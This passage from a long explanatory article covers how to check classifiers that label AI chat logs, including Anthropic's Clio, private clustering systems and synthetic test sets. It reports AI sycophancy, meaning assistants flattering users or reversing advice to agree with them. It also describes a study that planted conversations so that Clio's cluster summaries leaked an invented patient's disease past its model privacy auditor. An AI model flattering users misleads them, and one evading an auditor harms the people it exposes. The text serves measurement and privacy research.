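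The cluster reviewers probably worked from summaries, because Tamkin and colleagues illustrate right and wrong assignments by quoting Clio's summaries of the conversations. An assignment would then count as correct if it matched the summary, even where the summary was wrong. With 93 percent of summaries accurate and 97 percent of assignments matching their summary, about 90 percent of conversations would be both summarised and assigned correctly, if the two kinds of error are unrelated. That is accurate enough to show that many people ask Claude for help with code, but it may not be for a topic that makes up 1 percent of conversations, because misplaced conversations from larger topics could account for much of the cluster.

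### Why a rank correlation is not an error rate

People and Claude also rated the 200 conversations for harm, from 1 (completely benign) to 5 (needs immediate review). Their ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.84. This measure replaces each score with its rank and measures how closely the two sets of ranks agree, so a value of 1 means that both put the conversations in the same order.

Two raters can rank conversations in the same order yet give every one a different score. Suppose people rate 100 conversations and give 50 of them a 1, 30 a 2, 15 a 3 and 5 a 4, while a model scores every conversation one point higher. The rank correlation is 1. But if a company treats every conversation scored 3 or above as concerning, the human scores flag 20 conversations and the model's scores flag 50. The model catches all 20 but wrongly flags 30 of the other 80, a specificity of 62.5 percent.

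Tamkin and colleagues wanted to use the scores to compare conversations and clusters, so a correlation was a reasonable choice. But it can't be used in the correction formulas, which need sensitivity and specificity at a stated cut-off. The correlation may also be higher than it would be on ordinary traffic. Half of the sample had already triggered a safety tool, so the scores were probably more spread out than usual, and raters agree more easily on the order of very different conversations than on the order of a hundred nearly harmless ones.

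### Using one model to grade another

After finding the harm score reliable, Tamkin and colleagues used it as ground truth to test Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. Across clusters in a sample of 500,000 conversations, the average harm score and the classifiers' flag rate had a correlation of 0.71.

The clusters where the two disagreed pointed to specific faults. The classifiers often flagged requests for help with résumés, perhaps because résumés contain many personal details and Anthropic bans using Claude to track people. They also flagged harmless programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. But they often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31 percent of the conversations in a cluster about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes.

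A person can settle some of these disagreements from the cluster's title. Advice on job applications is very unlikely to be dangerous, so the classifiers were almost certainly wrong about that cluster. Missed harm is harder to confirm. The classifiers flagged 60 percent of a cluster titled as uncensored fiction with extreme sexual and violent content, and the other 40 percent could be misses or milder stories. Anthropic warns that a cluster's title tends to reflect its most concerning conversations and can sound worse than the typical conversation. One cause is an instruction in the prompts for the model to slightly prefer names that clearly describe harmful behaviour.

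A correlation across clusters is also weak evidence of agreement on single conversations. In a cluster of 100 conversations, the harm score might flag ten and the classifiers ten different ones. The two would appear to agree because both rates would be 10 percent.

Mistakes that both models make are a more serious problem, because comparing the models reveals only their disagreements. Suppose 100 conversations are truly harmful and both models catch the same 70 and miss the same 30, perhaps because the users phrased those requests as jokes. The models agree on all 100, so an analyst who took one of them as ground truth would conclude that the other had perfect sensitivity, when its true sensitivity is 70 percent. To find any of the 30 missed conversations, a person would have to read some of those that neither model flagged.

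Clio's privacy auditor, a model meant to read cluster summaries and remove any that contain private details, can fail badly. Annamalai and colleagues inserted their own conversations into the local copy of Clio to make it reveal what an invented patient had told the assistant. Across four families of models, they obtained 163 cluster summaries from which they could confidently identify the patient's disease. The auditor marked none of these as a privacy violation and gave more than half the best possible rating. A more capable Claude model used as the auditor also marked none.

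The private examples in Anthropic's test of the auditor contained details such as names and addresses, whereas the leaked summaries combined an age, a sex and some symptoms. The auditor's explanations for its high ratings cited the absence of names and locations. Whether such a summary is private is debatable, since each detail in it is common. Annamalai and colleagues reply that Clio's stated aim covers anything that could identify a person, and that the combination did. Either way, the auditor's 98 percent accuracy on one kind of example did not carry over to another, so the transport assumption failed.

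### What clusters leave out or exaggerate

If only 30 users received dangerous medical flattery in a month, their conversations would either fall below Clio's minimum cluster size and be left out of the results, or end up in a larger cluster about health questions. Anthropic also merges clusters that are too small to publish separately, so one published cluster can combine unrelated activities. The company estimates that about 10 percent of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, and a single cluster can describe these only in part.

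Summaries also lose other information. Tamkin and colleagues list sarcasm, slang, phrases that depend on context, and recent news as things the model could misread. Even the full transcript might not reveal a user's intent, because the user can hide it or spread a harmful project over several requests to different assistants. The system also covers only conversations, so nobody can learn from it whether the nurse bought the van.

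Questions about behaviour create the opposite problem, in which the model reports things that are hardly there. If a researcher asks Claude what was wrong with the assistant's reply and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will name a fault in every conversation. Anthropic reports that minor behaviour can then appear under severe labels. A correct answer given without hedging can be labelled "overconfidence", and agreement with the user can be labelled "uncritical sycophancy". A study of flattery based on these clusters could report a high rate even if the assistant had mostly agreed with people who were right.

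Anthropic saw this kind of error when it let three outside research groups run studies through Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Staff read every open-ended cluster description before sharing it, and they withdrew the answers to one University of Oxford question because they strongly suspected that the question's wording had produced misleading descriptions. People who read only clusters can therefore sometimes notice an error, but they are less likely to do so when the descriptions are plausible. Anthropic acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the underlying conversations.

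Clio also produces different clusters when run twice on the same data, which is another reason to estimate rates with fixed categories, as Anthropic itself recommends. Tamkin and colleagues describe Clio's results as preliminary leads that need further validation before anyone bases a decision on them. They do not ban accounts automatically based on a cluster, and they caution that Clio can't prove a behaviour is absent.

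### What 200 authorised readings could settle

Anthropic's reviewers read 200 conversations to check the summaries. The same amount of reading could test a label directly. In the nurse's study, the classifier flagged 1,700 of 10,000 conversations as flattering. Suppose authorised staff read the full transcripts of 100 flagged conversations and 100 unflagged ones, chosen at random from each group, and find flattery in 47 of the flagged and 2 of the unflagged. Weighting each result by the size of its group gives an estimate of the true rate:

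0.17 × 47% + 0.83 × 2% = 9.7%

The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 8 to 14 percent, but it excludes the published 17 percent. Reading 200 conversations drawn at random from all 10,000 would give a slightly wider interval, about 7 to 15 percent if 20 were flattering. The split sample also shows where the classifier goes wrong, because staff could check whether most of the 53 false flags were ordinary warmth.

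Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged group. Finding two cases in 100 unflagged conversations is compatible with a true share between 0.6 and 7 percent, and the unflagged group is nearly five times as large as the flagged one. A company with time to read more should therefore read mostly unflagged conversations, even though the classifier will have been right not to flag nearly all of them.

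For rare behaviour, 200 readings are far too few to estimate how many cases the classifier missed. If staff found no cases in 100 unflagged conversations, the true share could still be as high as 3 percent by the rule of three, which is 30 times the rate of a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 conversations. Reading the flagged conversations would still show how many of the flags were false.

### What stricter privacy costs

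Privacy researchers are pressing companies to reveal less than Clio does. The attack by Annamalai and colleagues recovered the disease of 39 percent of the invented patients when tested with Claude models and 1,000 other chats in the sample. A model guessing from what the attacker already knew was right for 22 percent. In a sample of 100,000 chats, a cautious version of the attack, which guessed only when it found a match, succeeded for 2 percent of the patients.

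Anthropic considers attacks of this kind impractical, since an outsider would have to plant conversations without knowing when a study was sampling or what its questions were. It also commissioned a privacy audit from a team at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users from published clusters and could not, though they did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially, which will hide more uncommon behaviour. Annamalai and colleagues want a mathematical guarantee, arguing that the audit does not rule out their attack because the auditors did not consider outside researchers, or people they know, planting conversations.

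Differential privacy provides one. A program satisfies it if, for any possible set of results, adding or removing one conversation changes the probability only within a fixed limit:

P(result with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

The same must hold with the two sides swapped. δ is a tiny allowance for failure. A smaller ε means stronger privacy: ignoring δ, one conversation can multiply the probability of a result by at most about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10.

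Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built *Urania*, a system like Clio that meets this definition. It adds random noise when finding cluster centres and again when measuring cluster sizes, then drops any cluster whose noisy size is too small. The system samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a model picks up to five keywords for each conversation, usually from a list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and passes the keywords with the highest noisy counts to another model, which writes the cluster summary without seeing any conversations. Occasionally the noise lets an empty cluster pass the size test. The system then gives it random keywords, so its summary describes conversations that never took place.

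Liu and colleagues tested Urania on public chats and measured what share of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in Urania's output. The share was 91 percent without noise, 72 percent with the clustering step's ε at 10, 46 percent with ε at 8, and 8 percent with ε at 2, the strictest setting tested. At that setting, the number of clusters had fallen from about 3,700 to 300. The non-private version makes mistakes too, so coverage of its topics is an imperfect standard, but a loss this large would hide most of the less common uses.

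Language models that compared the two kinds of summary nevertheless preferred the private ones 62 to 70 percent of the time, including 64 percent at the strictest setting. They judged one conversation at a time, so the comparison could not reveal that most topics were missing. When a model rated the summaries separately against the original conversations, both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies Urania to Google users' prompts for generating and editing images. It cites the models' preference as evidence of the method's quality, but the low absolute scores are at least as relevant.

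In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) used a harder test, in which a model saw only the published output of each private system and answered factual questions about the data, such as how two categories compared in size. The model answered 3 to 23 percent of the questions correctly from Urania's output, depending on the dataset and the privacy setting, and 53 to 72 percent from the output of their own system, also called SHIP. SHIP sorts conversations into fixed categories chosen to suit the questions and releases an artificial table with similar statistics, so the test favours it over a system built for open-ended exploration. The reference answers also used the same three-level category structure as SHIP, and Chen, Ni and colleagues have not measured how much that helped.

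SHIP also loses rare and complex cases. Uncommon categories can fall below the privacy threshold, so a model fills the gaps by predicting likely categories. In a separate test on conversations that moved between several topics, SHIP produced too many short sequences and failed to recover the long ones. *CALLIOPE* (2026) instead uses a model to propose topics from the most common keywords. A model then assigns each conversation to a topic based on its summary, so anything the summary omitted is still missing.

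Formal privacy sacrifices much less accuracy for a simple rate. A company could publish the count of 1,700 flattery labels from the nurse's study with ε = 1 by adding the kind of noise that Urania adds to its cluster sizes. The noise would change the count by three or fewer about 97 percent of the time, which would move the published 17 percent by at most 0.03 percentage points. The true rate is 10 percent, so nearly all of the error would come from the classifier.

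## Synthetic test conversations

A company that lets nobody read its users' conversations can test its classifier on synthetic ones. The testers choose a label, have a language model write a conversation that fits it, run the conversation through the pipeline and check whether it gets the same label. Anyone may read these conversations because no user wrote them, and the testers can generate as many examples of a rare behaviour as they need. To find 500 real examples of a behaviour that occurs in one chat in 10,000, they would have to search about five million chats. Error rates measured on synthetic conversations apply to private ones only if the transport assumption holds, meaning that the classifier has the same error rates on both.

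### Clio's reconstruction tests

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio in this way. They wrote a list of broad categories by hand, such as financial planning and investment. A version of Claude trained to be helpful without the usual refusals proposed narrower subjects within each, such as how the S&P 500 has performed against other indexes. Claude then wrote several user requests for each subject, varying the length, tone and language at random, and continued each conversation as if it were answering a real user. This produced one set of 19,476 ordinary conversations in 20 categories and another of 19,488 conversations in 18 concerning categories, such as illegal drug manufacture and dangerous do-it-yourself medical procedures. The team spread the conversations evenly over 15 languages.

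Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without access to the categories. The team then gave it the original list and had it assign each cluster to the best-fitting category. Clio recovered the right category for 94 percent of the ordinary conversations, compared with 5 percent for guessing, and for 84 percent of the concerning ones. On the ordinary set, accuracy ranged from 92.7 percent in Georgian to 95.4 percent in English, with about 1,300 conversations per language. But Claude both wrote and read the Georgian conversations, so the test did not cover the misspellings, slang and mixed languages of real Georgian users.

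Tamkin and colleagues offer three explanations for the ten-point drop on concerning conversations. Claude may have been evasive when it summarised harmful material. It may also have been evasive when it wrote the material, which would have made some conversations poor examples of their category. And some categories overlap, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice. Only evasive summarising is a fault in Clio, since the other two problems would lower even a perfect system's score. About 3,100 concerning conversations ended up in the wrong category. Reading a few hundred of them would show which explanation matters most, and privacy rules don't prevent this because the conversations are synthetic.

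Nobody decided in advance whether a reply should be flattering, so these tests provide no error rate for labels of that kind.

The test in which Clio's privacy auditor scored 98 percent also used synthetic cases. The team took 607 clean examples from a real Clio run and made 630 private ones by having models and people insert invented details into clean summaries. This design is better than writing private and clean examples separately, because the two groups share a style and the testers know exactly what they added. But the test measures only how well the auditor finds the kinds of detail the team thought to insert.

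The auditor misclassified about 25 examples, but Tamkin and colleagues don't report how many were missed details and how many were false alarms. On real data, the auditor marked about 1.5 percent of conversation summaries as private. If it had wrongly marked 2 percent of clean summaries, which was its overall error rate on the test, that share would have been at least 2 percent. Its false alarm rate on real summaries must therefore have been lower than 2 percent.

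### Easy cases and even categories

A model asked for a flattering conversation will usually write an obvious one. Suppose 95 percent of a synthetic test set is clear-cut, but half of the private conversations are borderline:

| | Labels correct | Share of synthetic test set | Share of private conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-cut conversations | 96% | 95% | 50% |
| Borderline conversations | 60% | 5% | 50% |
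| Overall accuracy | | 94% | 78% |

Accuracy falls from 94 percent on synthetic conversations to 78 percent on private ones, even though only the mix of conversations changes. If accuracy in each set is the same for flattering and unflattering conversations, sensitivity and specificity are both 78 percent on private data. If 10 percent of private conversations are flattering, the classifier would then flag about 28 percent. Using the synthetic error rates to correct that figure would only lower it to about 25 percent.

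Evenly filled categories also make a test easier. Suppose a system correctly places 94 percent of the conversations from each of 20 categories and scatters the rest evenly over the other 19. If each category holds 5 percent of the conversations, 94 percent of those assigned to any category belong there. But if one category holds only 0.5 percent of real traffic, the system correctly assigns 0.47 percent of all conversations to it and wrongly adds 0.31 percent from other categories. Only 60 percent of the conversations assigned to it belong there, and its published share is 0.78 percent rather than 0.5 percent.

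Reweighting the test by topic would correct for uneven categories, but not for the share of borderline cases.

### How model-written users differ from real ones

Models also write differently from the people they imitate. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) summarised what each user was trying to do in 1,000 real conversations, drawn from two public collections and covering 16 kinds of task. They then had seven user simulators attempt the same tasks with an assistant and compared the results. Real users typed about 150 words per conversation over seven turns. The six simulators that were general models with written instructions typed between 309 and 2,102 words. They also tended to disclose more about themselves, give the assistant more positive feedback and express joy more often. Most of them made far fewer grammatical errors, although one version of GPT-5.2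 made slightly more than real users.

UserLM, a model trained specifically to imitate users, came much closer to real users in what it asked for and how it reacted to answers. The comparison favoured it, though, because it was trained on WildChat, the source of some of the real conversations. It also wrote too little, about 90 words per conversation.

Even a strong model given plenty of context writes user messages that differ from real ones. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, a 2026 paper, describes a test in which GPT-5 read 998 WildChat conversations up to the last user message and wrote the most likely next one. A model then scored how much each message resembled a user's, and the real messages averaged 4.07 while GPT-5's averaged 2.94. Real messages were shorter and less formal, but the largest difference was in how users paced the information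 they gave.

Pacing could change how a classifier labels the nurse's conversation. A simulated nurse might put the $40,000, the dog-grooming van and the missing market research into one opening message, but a real nurse might mention the savings in passing, ask about vans for a while, and admit much later that she has not looked into the competition. A classifier that reads only part of a long conversation would do well on the simulated version and could miss the flattery in the real one.

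Hiring people to write test chats might not help. In *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a guide to private synthetic data, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) expect contractors who talk to an assistant for a research dataset to be more alike, more articulate and more likely to censor themselves than real users.

The distortion also depends on which model writes the conversations. Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?*, compared cyberbullying conversations written by three models with ones that teenagers produced in supervised role-play. All three models reproduced the broad structure, such as the imbalance of power between bully and victim. But GPT-4o toned down the harmful content, Grok 2 exaggerated the aggression, and Llama 3.3 came closest overall but blurred the differences between roles. Because the role-play was staged, real bullying may differ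 from both the teenagers' conversations and the models' versions. If models vary as much when they write flattery, a classifier's measured sensitivity will depend on whether the testers chose a model that tones it down or one that exaggerates it.

Few studies have measured how much these differences matter to a model that labels conversations. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) tested a model on a similar task, inferring facts about users from their conversations. Three people checked 1,983 of the inferences and rejected or doubted a much larger share of those drawn from real conversations than of those drawn from synthetic ones. The most common mistake, 54 percent of the failures, was generalising too far, such as concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French.

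*Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) reports how well classifiers could tell which dataset a simulated user had learned from, a task where guessing is right half the time. Classifiers trained on synthetic conversations were right 63 to 92 percent of the time on other synthetic conversations, while those trained on real conversations were right 59 to 75 percent of the time on the same test. So some of the cues that make synthetic conversations easy to sort are probably absent from real ones.

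Synthetic dialogue can still be good training material. *Can Large Language Models Generate Effective Datasets for Emotion Recognition in Conversations?* (2025) found that training on generated dialogues improved emotion classifiers' performance on three sets of dialogue from other sources. A classifier can learn to recognise anger from exaggerated examples, but its accuracy on such examples poorly predicts its accuracy on subtle ones.

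### One model family as writer and marker

When the same model family writes and labels the test conversations, both steps can share a mistaken idea of the category. Suppose the category is flattery, and the generator treats "what an inspired plan" as ordinary politeness. It will put the phrase into conversations meant to contain no flattery, and a classifier from the same family won't flag them. The test then shows no error because the classifier's labels match the intended ones, although most people reading the conversations would see flattery.

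Research on search engines has found this kind of bias. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025), GPT-4 scored search results more generously than human judges did and favoured queries and systems that resembled its own output. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), on software that ranks job applicants, recommends writing synthetic résumés with a model from one family and scoring them with a model from another. A company could do the same with test conversations. It would learn more by using several generators and reporting sensitivity and specificity separately for each. If a classifier catches 95 percent of one model's flattery and 70 percent of another's, there is no single sensitivity that the company could safely use in a correction formula.

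### Checking the intended labels

A conversation may also fail to contain what the testers asked for. A generator told to flatter the nurse might instead write a friendly reply that sensibly asks about competitors. If 10 of 100 supposedly flattering conversations contain no flattery, a perfect classifier would appear to have a sensitivity of 90 percent, while one that flags any friendly reply would appear to reach 100 percent.

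*K-Bench* (2026), a test of how assistants respond to people in mental health crises, used simulated patients, each with a written case description, to generate conversations of up to 20 turns. A detail in the case description might never come up, so the researchers selected conversations by hand based on the finished transcripts. For a flattery classifier, readers could label each synthetic conversation without knowing the intended label, and the testers could drop or relabel any that didn't match. This takes reading time but doesn't expose any user's conversations.

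*K-Bench* also compared embeddings of its simulated patients' messages with embeddings of 1,151 messages from real users. A company could run the same kind of comparison inside its restricted system and release only the result. The company could also train a program to tell synthetic conversations from private ones. If the program succeeded easily, the two sets would differ in some way, although the difference might not affect the flattery labels.

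### Pairs and planted conversations

A stronger test changes one thing at a time. The nurse's conversation gives three versions:

| What the nurse says | How the assistant replies | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| She has not checked the competition | Calls the plan inspired and raises no concerns | Flattering |
| She has not checked the competition | Equally warm, but says to check before spending her savings | Not flattering |
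| She has checked, and 60 customers have signed up | Calls the plan inspired and raises no concerns | Not flattering |

A classifier that flags the second version is probably reacting to warmth. One that flags the third is reacting to praise, whether or not the plan deserves it. Because each version differs from the first in only one way, the classifier can't get all three right by recognising a topic, a length or a generator's style. Testers can require all three labels to be correct before they count a scenario as passed. This reveals specific faults much better than overall accuracy does, but testers can't use the resulting pass rate in a correction formula, because private conversations don't come in sets of three.

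Testers can also plant synthetic conversations in the live pipeline by mixing them into the real sample before the screener runs. They keep a hidden list of the planted conversations and remove them from the published count. Suppose they plant 200 flattering conversations, the screener passes 170, and the classifier flags 150 of those. The classifier's sensitivity is 88 percent, but the whole pipeline's is 75 percent, because the screener removed 30 conversations before they reached the classifier. Testing the classifier alone would not reveal that loss, or any damage done by redaction or by cutting long messages short. Annamalai and colleagues used planted conversations to attack a copy of Clio, and a company could use the same technique as a routine check.

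Planted conversations measure how well the pipeline catches the flattery the testers wrote. They measure specificity much less well, because it depends on the variety of harmless conversations real people have.

### Labels from a change of mind

*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called Contrastive Anchor Probing. It records a model's answer when the model hasn't been given the user's preference, then checks whether the answer changes when the preference is supplied. This avoids asking a model to write sycophantic responses on purpose.

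The team chose 600 everyday topics on which reasonable people differ, 50 in each of 12 areas such as diet, money and relationships. It asked a model 30 times whether each topic was good or bad, and every answer had to begin with a verdict. If at least 80 percent of the answers gave the same verdict, that verdict became the model's anchor. In new conversations, the user expressed the opposite preference without giving a reason, and the team collected 30 more answers. It labelled an answer sycophantic if the verdict matched the user's preference and not sycophantic if it matched the anchor. The team also told the model not to mention the user's preference, so that a detector could not rely on phrases such as "I like your choice".

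This produced 290,460 labelled answers across 17 models. The share of reversals ranged from 5 percent for Gemini 3 Flash to 56 percent for Mistral 7B. By topic, it was highest on education, at 39 percent, and lowest on the environment, at 7 percent.

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether detectors could recognise a reversal from the answer alone. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen sycophantic answer higher than a randomly chosen steady one. Guessing would give 50 percent. The best detector, trained on these data, averaged 70 percent. Two general-purpose models given only instructions averaged 59 and 54 percent, and the trained detectors did worse on answers from models not included in their training. These scores don't predict how a company's classifier would perform, because the two general-purpose models were small and a company's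 classifier would normally also see the user's message. But they suggest that a single answer can contain little evidence of a reversal, since a reply that calls a plan good looks the same whether the assistant rated it good from the start or changed its assessment to agree with the user.

The labels have weaknesses too. A topic passes the 80 percent rule even if 6 of the 30 neutral answers disagree with the rest. On such a topic, a model that ignored the user's preference would still have about 20 percent of its answers labelled sycophantic. Comparing the reversal rate with the share of neutral answers that already disagreed would remove that error. The method also labels every reversal as sycophancy, although a preference is sometimes a good reason to change the advice. Jiang and colleagues suspect that models change their advice more often on personal topics, where users are entitled to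 their own tastes. Finally, the method can't detect flattery without a reversal. An assistant that would have liked the nurse's plan anyway would count as steady even if it praised the plan extravagantly.

### Many conversations, few situations

A large synthetic test set may contain much less variety than its size suggests. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) generated examples of four unwanted behaviours, including sycophancy, by adding a fixed vector for each behaviour to a model's internal state as it wrote. Stronger steering made the responses less diverse. The team then compared detectors trained on these responses with detectors trained on examples that a model had written in response to instructions. The best steered data produced better detectors for three of the four behaviours, but only 41 of 136 steering configurations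 did better than instructions. Success depended on text that showed the behaviour clearly, made sense and varied enough, all at once.

These detectors used the synthetic text for training, but repetition also weakens a test, because conversations built on one situation tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians adjust the sample size for this:

effective size = number of conversations / (1 + (variants per situation − 1) × correlation)

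The correlation is 0 if results for variants of one situation are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Suppose a test has 1,000 conversations made from 20 situations with 50 variants each, and the correlation is 0.5. The effective size is then 39, so a measured accuracy of 94 percent has a margin of error of about 7 points, compared with 1.5 points for 1,000 independent conversations. Writing 1,000 different situations is therefore a better use of effort than writing 50 variants of each of 20.

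### Synthetic text made from real logs

A generator could imitate private conversations much more closely if it were trained on them. Ponomareva and colleagues distinguish this approach from making synthetic data without any real records, as with Clio's test sets. They warn that text from a generator trained on real records is not automatically private, because models can memorise and repeat their training data. Differential privacy reduces that risk.

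Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets*, proposed using such generators in place of data that nobody may inspect. They worked at Google on systems that learn from text on people's phones without collecting it. In one experiment, they used public posts from a programming forum as a stand-in for private messages and simulated a phone keyboard fault that joined the first two words of some sentences into one. Engineers would have noticed a rise in unknown words but could not have looked at them. A generator trained with differential privacy produced "i have" and "i am" as the most common unknown words, revealing the fault.

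Augenstein and colleagues also listed human labelling as a possible future use of synthetic examples, but said it would need far more realistic text than finding faults did. In a modern version, a company would train a language model on its private chats, limiting each chat's influence on every training step and adding random noise. People would then label a sample of the model's output and compare their labels with the classifier's.

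How well this would work depends on what information survives the noise. *SynBench* (2025) tested private text generation on nine datasets and calls it an unsolved problem. Quality fell further the more the private text differed from the generator's earlier training data, and even under strict privacy settings, the researchers could still detect traces of whether a given text had been in the private data. *ContinuousBench* (2026) reports that private generation loses much of the specific factual knowledge that ordinary synthetic text preserves. It predicts a smaller loss for tasks such as sorting by topic or sentiment, which often need only broad patterns of style and wording.

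In *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (2025), for example, classifiers trained on the private synthetic text did worse than those trained on the originals, but they did much better at identifying causes of death from autopsy reports than at identifying the genres of books. One reason is that more than 95 percent of the autopsy reports name the cause of death outright. The nurse's case is more like the books, because its label depends on one remark about competitors and a reply that ignores it. A generator that made that remark vaguer could produce a conversation in which the praise is deserved.

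Methods for generating synthetic text from private data are improving. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) presents a method that produced text closer to the private data than two earlier methods did, on every measure and in all four settings tested. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require training a generator. Each user's device turns a text into an embedding and finds which region of the embedding space it falls in. The system keeps only regions that contain many texts, calculates a noisy average for each, and uses a model to turn those averages back into text. On four datasets, the synthetic text was about as useful as that from a leading method that needs all the original texts in one place.

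Bao and colleagues designed their system to avoid producing anything close to an unusual text, to further protect the person who wrote it. People could read its output to see which common, harmless conversations the classifier wrongly flags, and that would help with specificity. But the output would lack dangerous flattery that only a few users receive, so testers would still have to invent those cases.

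## Public, donated and study conversations shared with consent

Some users have agreed to let other people read their real conversations. Researchers can label these conversations by hand and measure a classifier's errors directly, without relying on a model to imitate users. The results apply to private conversations only under the transport assumption, so it matters who agreed to share, what they were using the assistant for, and how much of each conversation the labellers saw.

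### Where readable conversations come from

The best-known public log is WildChat, which was collected through a public website that offered free access to OpenAI's models. *WildChat* (2024) explains that visitors had to accept a data-sharing agreement and then a second confirmation before chatting. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) quotes the confirmation: "By clicking OK, I agree that my data may be published or shared." The first release contains just over a million conversations, about half of them in English, and a later one contains 4.7 million. Anyone can download the conversations, so outsiders can check and dispute their labels.

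In data donation, users export their own chat history and give it to researchers. European data protection law gives people a right to the personal data a company holds about them, and ChatGPT lets users export their full history. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues paid 300 people $5 each for their conversations and received about 138,000, the earliest from December 2022. Commercial data providers also collect donations. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories from paid volunteers recruited by one such provider. Only authorised members of the research team could access the raw text.

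Researchers can also recruit people to hold new conversations with an assistant the researchers choose. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) used 838 conversations in which people discussed moral or personal topics with either a highly sycophantic chatbot or a less sycophantic one. As with synthetic data, the researchers knew which chatbot was in each conversation, but real people wrote the user messages. Participants can also label their own conversations. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) collected participants' ratings of their own satisfaction, which no outside reader can know for certain. Most of these participants were students and the conversations were in Chinese, so the researchers advise retesting any classifier built on the ratings before using it elsewhere.

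### OpenAI's test on WildChat

Chatterji and colleagues used WildChat to test the classifiers behind their study of ChatGPT. For most labels, three in-house annotators each labelled 149 messages, and the label that most of them chose counted as correct. A senior annotator broke ties. The team had chosen its prompts and models on a separate set of 46 messages. Agreement, measured by kappa, was as follows:

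| Label | Model and human plurality (95% interval) | One person and another |
|---|---|---|
| Related to paid work or not | 0.83 (0.72 to 0.92) | 0.66 |
| Intent: asking, doing or expressing | 0.74 (0.64 to 0.83) | 0.60 |
| Broad topic | 0.56 (0.46 to 0.65) | 0.47 |
| Interaction quality: good, bad or unknown | 0.14 (0.01 to 0.27) | 0.20 |

Two annotators labelled 100 messages using the 332 work activities, and their agreement was low, with a kappa of only 0.37. Because two annotators can't provide a plurality label to compare the model's labels with, Chatterji and colleagues give no comparable figure for the model.

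On the first three labels, the model appears to agree with people better than people agree with each other. Part of that advantage comes from comparing the model with the annotators' combined answers. For example, if half the messages are work-related and three annotators each label 90 percent of all messages correctly, with independent mistakes, any two of them have a kappa of 0.64. The majority label of the three is right 97 percent of the time, so a fourth, equally accurate annotator would have a kappa of 0.76 with it.

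Chatterji and colleagues also report a fairer comparison, which treats the model as one more annotator and recalculates the whole group's agreement. Adding the model raised the group's kappa from 0.66 to 0.68 for work, from 0.60 to 0.63 for intent and from 0.46 to 0.48 for topic, but lowered it from 0.13 to 0.10 for interaction quality. So on the first three labels, the model agreed with individual annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, or slightly better.

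The correction formulas need sensitivity and specificity, so kappa has to be roughly converted to estimate how much these errors might matter. If half the test messages were work-related, a sensitivity and specificity of 92 percent would give a kappa of 0.84, close to the measured value. Correcting for those error rates would change the published increase in the share of non-work messages from 53 to 73 percent into an increase from about 54 to 77 percent. The finding would still hold, provided the classifier makes errors at similar rates on private messages.

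The test also showed that the topic classifier applied the self-expression label less often than the annotators did, so the small share of ChatGPT use that the study reports for this category may be too low. The intent classifier was somewhat more likely than people to label a message as a request to do a task.

Interaction quality is the weakest label, and even the annotators barely agreed on it. The model chose "bad" more often than people did on the 46 development messages, but less often on the 149 test messages, so even the direction of the bias could not be inferred from the smaller set. Chatterji and colleagues kept the classifier because they consider a user's satisfaction inherently hard to infer from text. They also compared its labels with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

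### What the annotators did not see

The annotators saw the user's message and a one-sentence, model-written summary of at most 25 words. To judge interaction quality, they also saw the user's next message. They never saw the assistant's reply, because replies are often long and can take an expert to evaluate.

That is a reasonable way to test labels about what a user wants, but it can't validate a label about what the assistant did. In the nurse's case, the annotators would see her last message and perhaps a summary of her request for feedback on a dog-grooming business. They would see the same text whether the assistant had called the plan inspired or told her to check the competition, so they couldn't say whether a flattery classifier had labelled the reply correctly. A company couldn't use the 0.83 for work to support its flattery rate, because that score comes from a test of labels about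 what users want.

The summaries also weaken the test for labels about the user. OpenAI's prompt asked the model to describe the user's intent in the last message, which is close to what the annotators had to judge. One of the prompt's examples describes a user rewriting an email to neighbours about plumbing, from which an annotator could easily infer that the message is not for work. If the model misread a message, an annotator might repeat its mistake, and if the classifier made the same mistake, its label would count as correct. Because WildChat is public, the team could have tested for this by giving some annotators the earlier messages instead of the summary.

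### Tests in which people read the replies

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) tested labels about chatbot replies in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They collected the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, 391,562 messages in all. A Gemini model scored the messages against 28 descriptions, six of which covered forms of sycophancy, such as telling users that their ideas have historic importance. For each description, the researchers took 10 messages that the model had flagged and 10 chosen at random. Three members of the team labelled each of the 560 messages without seeing the model's answer.

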